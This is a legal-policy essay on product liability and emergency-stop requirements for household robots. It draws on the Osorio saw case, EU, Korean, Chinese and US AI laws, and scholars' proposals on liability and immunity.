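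At $150 a saw, SawStop would pay for itself if it prevented one injury as costly as Osorio's for every 10,000 saws sold. The court didn't require Osorio to prove that it would. Under Massachusetts law, the cost of the alternative design is only one factor for the jury to balance, and the design doesn't have to be in use already. Torruella cites an earlier case in which a jury found a snowmobile defective even though nobody had suggested another design.

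Ryobi also argued that the verdict condemned a whole class of products, cheap portable saws. It relied on a case about the Volkswagen microbus, which protected people less well in a crash than an ordinary car. The court there had refused to put a "strait-jacket on design" by holding one class of vehicle to the standards of another. Torruella answered that lawsuits against a whole class of products lack an alternative design, whereas this jury had heard one debated at length. That answer seems a little too quick, because a saw that costs nearly twice as much is arguably a different product. The opinion gives makers little help in telling an improved product from a different one.

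Osorio had also removed a guide that came with the saw and wasn't using the blade guard, and the jury found him 35% at fault. If he had won only on negligence, that might have reduced his award to $975,000. But the jury also found that Ryobi had broken an implied warranty that the saw was fit for ordinary use, so he kept the full amount. Osorio argued that people commonly remove such equipment and that Ryobi should have designed the saw for that. A robot maker can expect the same argument if an owner tapes over the stop button.

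### The home robot in court

Suppose the home robot is sold with no limit on how it carries a knife, and its owner turns round into the blade. Her expert proposes a robot that chops in a closed food processor and never carries a bare blade at more than 0.25 m/s. To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose these changes cost €90 per robot. Without them, one robot in 2,000 causes a serious stabbing during its life, at a cost of €500,000, or an average of €250 per robot. If the changes would prevent four in five of these injuries, they would save an average of €200 per robot, which is more than they cost, so the design without them is defective.

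The maker's own risk assessment would be important evidence. If its team gave a knife wound the highest severity score before the robot went on sale, the maker can hardly argue that nobody foresaw such an injury. This might tempt a maker to write less down, but having no assessment would look worse.

The maker's best defence may be that the alternative makes the robot less useful. The robot couldn't carve a roast, and someone who can't hold a knife may have bought it partly to do that. A jury might well accept slow, guarded carving, but it would be much less likely to accept a bare blade moving at full speed through a room with a toddler in it.

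A maker might put the stop only in a phone app. Adding a red button and its relay might cost €40 per robot, or €400,000 for 10,000 robots, which would be worth spending if it prevented even one €500,000 injury. An injured person would still have to show that the button would have prevented her own injury. She would probably fail if the robot hit her at full speed in a small kitchen, because even a remote button needs more than five metres of warning. She would have a strong case if the robot pinned her arm against a wall for a minute while a relative searched for the phone.

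The law gives makers much less reason to fit a spending cap. One of Rachum-Twaig's main complaints in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, an analysis of liability for robots that use AI, is that product liability commonly covers only physical injury and property damage. An owner whose robot orders 400 unwanted chickens has suffered neither and has to rely on contract law. Product liability also generally doesn't apply to services, so it may not help someone hurt by a robot that she uses as part of a service rather than one she has bought.

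### Older laws that require a stop

The law sometimes requires a stop directly, so that nobody has to argue about it after an accident. In 1893, according to Perez, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, which act along the train, so that the engineer "can control its speed". A later US rule requires lawn mower blades to stop when the user lets go. On the day the appeals court decided Osorio's case, US product-safety regulators voted 5–0 to begin work on a rule for power saws, according to Torts Today (2011), a law blog. Gass had been pressing for such a rule for eight years.

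Lawsuits can give makers a reason to delay safety features, and a rule of this kind also removes that reason by binding every maker from the same date. Osorio alleged that the big saw makers had all avoided flesh detection because if one adopted it, the others would be easier to sue for not having it. Whether or not that was true of saws, robot makers have the same incentive. Once one company sells a good knife constraint, people injured by a competitor's robot can cite it in court as proof that such a constraint is feasible.

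### Three EU laws

Three EU laws could apply to makers of robots over the next two years.

| Law | Applies from | What the maker must build | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | No particular device, but a product as safe as people are entitled to expect | Design, test and update records that a court may order the maker to disclose |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Normally an emergency stop, and limits that keep a self-learning machine within its defined task and space | Technical file for 10 years, log of safety software versions for 5, data on safety decisions for 1 |
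| AI Act, for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | A way for a person to stop the system in a safe state | Technical file that covers human oversight, instructions for users, automatic logs |

The AI Act has the most explicit stop requirement of the three. Under Article 14(4)(e), the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or specify how to reach one. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the stop.

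The EU has postponed this requirement. The high-risk rules were about to take effect before the technical standards behind them were ready (Caroli, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and moved the dates. The final text sets fixed dates instead of making them depend on when the standards are ready, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk. The deadline for AI in regulated products is August 2028.

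The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's lists of product laws, a change that matters more to a robot maker. Products under Section A have to meet the Act's own technical requirements, while products under Section B mostly follow the rules of their own sector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. So Article 14(4)(e) probably won't bind a robot directly if the robot counts as machinery, even after August 2028. Caroli writes that the European Parliament had wanted such an exemption for several industries, arguing that they were already heavily regulated and that a second set of rules would duplicate the first.

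For machinery, the argument about duplication is fairly good, because the Machinery Regulation itself requires an emergency stop. The main exception is where a stop wouldn't reduce the risk. For machines that learn or act with some autonomy, the regulation also says that the control system must not make the machine act outside the task and movement space the maker has defined, which is close to the common-sense constraints. This would restrict the robot very little if the maker's definition were "household tasks, anywhere in the home", but much more if it included "no bare blade outside the marked worktop". If a self-learning system performs a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. A maker can avoid that assessment by keeping machine learning out of the safety filter and the stop circuit, which is good engineering anyway.

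But the home robot may not legally count as machinery. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a cooking robot with Wi-Fi might be excluded on those grounds. The AI Act's stop requirement could then still apply through the rules on radio equipment, but only if the robot's AI is a safety component and the robot needs an outside assessment. The same robot sold to a restaurant would more clearly be machinery. A maker who wants to sell to both homes and restaurants should settle the classification early and might as well fit the emergency stop either way.

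The Product Liability Directive covers both versions of the robot if they go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by the home robot could claim against the company that wrote the planner as well as the robot's maker. A court deciding whether the robot is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. If the maker still controls the software, it can't escape liability by arguing that the defect was only a missing safety update. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the buyer of the chickens can't claim under it either.

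The directive also changes who has to prove what. If an injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. It can do the same if a defect is likely but the robot is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The maker needs records to rebut these presumptions. For the home robot, these should include the risk scores, the weekly stop tests, the checker's rates of missed dangers and false refusals, and the version of the planner in each robot on each day.

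### What laws about AI require

Perez surveyed forty instruments written to govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement or power to stop something.

| Law | What it can halt | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in operation | When the person overseeing it intervenes |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation | Imminent harm to life or body |
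| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A system in operation | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The provision of a system that breaches safety duties | After an investigation |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal output or the whole service | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A service | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a breach |
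| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system | The licensee disables the labelling of AI output |

Only the first three apply to a system while it is running. A robot could comply with the last one while swinging a knife, as long as its output had the right label. But the survey understates what the law requires of robots, because Perez left out laws, such as vehicle codes, that regulate older activities that now use AI. The Machinery Regulation isn't among the forty in the survey either. The more demanding rules for a robot maker are often in ordinary product law.

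Korea's emergency shutdown rule comes closest to what a bystander would want. To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that developers build the shutdown function, so a robot maker could receive a lawful request to use a function that its robots don't have. Perez also doubts that a power shared across the whole central government would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does little about this beyond funding research into how to implement the shutdown.

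China's binding rules on stopping AI systems mainly concern online services. The 2026 measures on human-like AI require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit functions or stop the service, and to keep the records. They might apply to a home robot that chats with its owner like a companion, but they don't cover what its arm does. For humanoid robots, the closest thing to a rulebook is the set of standards the industry ministry plans to have by 2028. In voluntary guidelines published in 2024, industry groups in Shanghai also asked makers to prepare risk warnings and emergency responses.

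The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, or shut it down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. When Perez reviewed the bill on 4 October, it had one cosponsor and had gone to a House subcommittee.

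The bill targets large AI developers, so it probably wouldn't bind a company that builds 10,000 kitchen robots. It could still affect the robots if their planner runs on a large developer's model. Even without the bill, on 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned only on 1 July. A home robot that relied on one of them might have lost its planner while a pan was on the hob. Its maker should therefore treat losing the model as a stop that can happen at any time, and test that the robot reaches its safe state without it.

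### The dispute over a general duty

Rachum-Twaig argues that courts will struggle with robots that learn, because it is hard to establish what reasonable care would have been when nobody could foresee what the robot would do. The maker may also be no better placed than anyone else to judge the risk. Rachum-Twaig therefore proposes setting the level of care in advance. Makers and operators would have to monitor robots for unusual behaviour and warn people at risk, build in an emergency brake or shutdown, and keep repairing the software after the sale. They would be presumed negligent if they failed to do this. If they complied, product liability would no longer apply, and an injured person would have to prove actual negligence.

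This would give makers a clear target. It also treats stopping sensibly, since a missing shutdown could count as a design defect and a careless remote shutdown could count as negligence, for instance if an operator halted a robot while it was lifting a patient. However, the list includes a stop but no constraints against severe outcomes. A robot with a good stop button, an alarm and regular updates would qualify even if it carried bare knives past toddlers at full speed, and the people it injured would lose the simpler claim. The argument from unpredictability is also weaker for severe outcomes, because anyone can foresee that a moving knife may stab someone without foreseeing every path the arm will take. It would be better to require constraints against such outcomes before giving makers this protection.

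In *Robotics & The Law*, Calo worries more about losing useful robots. Owners will use a versatile robot in ways its maker never thought of, and a maker who can be sued over all of those uses may sell a less versatile one. Calo suggests a limited immunity modelled on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for most of what their users do. A maker wouldn't have to answer in court if a guest tripped over a robot vacuum or a teenager reprogrammed a robot to menace his sister. Calo doesn't want total immunity and isn't certain this is exactly the right rule.

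The teenager is an easy case because the maker didn't choose that use, unlike cutting vegetables, which it advertised. Calo also suggests considering immunity for harm caused by safety features. This would reassure a maker who fears a lawsuit if the safety filter makes the robot brake hard for a child and spill hot oil on its owner. But it would also protect a maker whose humanoid crouches onto a toddler every time someone presses stop, even though a better stopping sequence might cost very little. Courts could probably distinguish these cases using the ordinary risk-utility test.

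Hubbard would keep the existing law. Lifts, cars and surgical robots all developed while people could sue over them, and in his view critics who say that liability holds back innovation rely on extreme examples and anecdotes. Immunity for sellers might not help sales, because owners would have to bear or insure against the costs of defective robots. If owners were immune too, the victims would pay. Where the law grants broad immunity, it usually regulates the activity's safety and gives victims some other compensation. He is just as critical of proposals to make sellers pay regardless of fault, because supporters seldom specify which accidents would be covered.

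Hubbard concedes that product liability cases need expert witnesses and cost so much that people bring them only when the damages are high. Someone who needs three stitches will probably get nothing. This matters less for the design duty, which concerns deaths and serious injuries. A bigger problem is delay. Osorio hurt his hand in 2005, and the appeals court ruled in 2011. In six years a maker could sell tens of thousands of robots that lack the same constraint, and damages can't bring back anyone those robots kill. That is the strongest reason to require some safeguards before the first sale, even if liability law works as well as Hubbard thinks.

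The usual objection to fixed rules is that they keep designs from changing. A law that required every robot to cut all power at the press of a button would suit a wheeled home robot but not a humanoid or a drone. Requiring a particular mechanism could also create a market for its inventor. In Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011), a critic of the Osorio ruling asked whether an inventor could create a market for his product through expert testimony. A legal mandate would create that market far more effectively than a verdict.

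Legislators can avoid most of this by specifying a result. The lawn mower rule sets a time limit for the blades to stop and leaves the design of the brake to the maker. A rule for robots could require that anyone within reach can stop the robot within a stated time, that it ends up in a state where it harms no one, and that its planner can't prevent this. A wheeled robot, a humanoid and a drone could each comply in a different way. Such a rule needs tests that show whether a robot complies, or it will be as vague as the AI Act's "safe state". Regulators could update the tests as robots change without amending the law.

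A maker that follows a good rule may still be sued. Hubbard describes two US Supreme Court cases about car makers that had followed federal safety standards. The court held that the standard for airbags blocked lawsuits under state law, but that a standard letting makers choose between two types of rear seat belt did not. So a robot maker that fits the minimum stop a rule allows, when a much better one costs €10 more, might still have to explain that choice to a jury.
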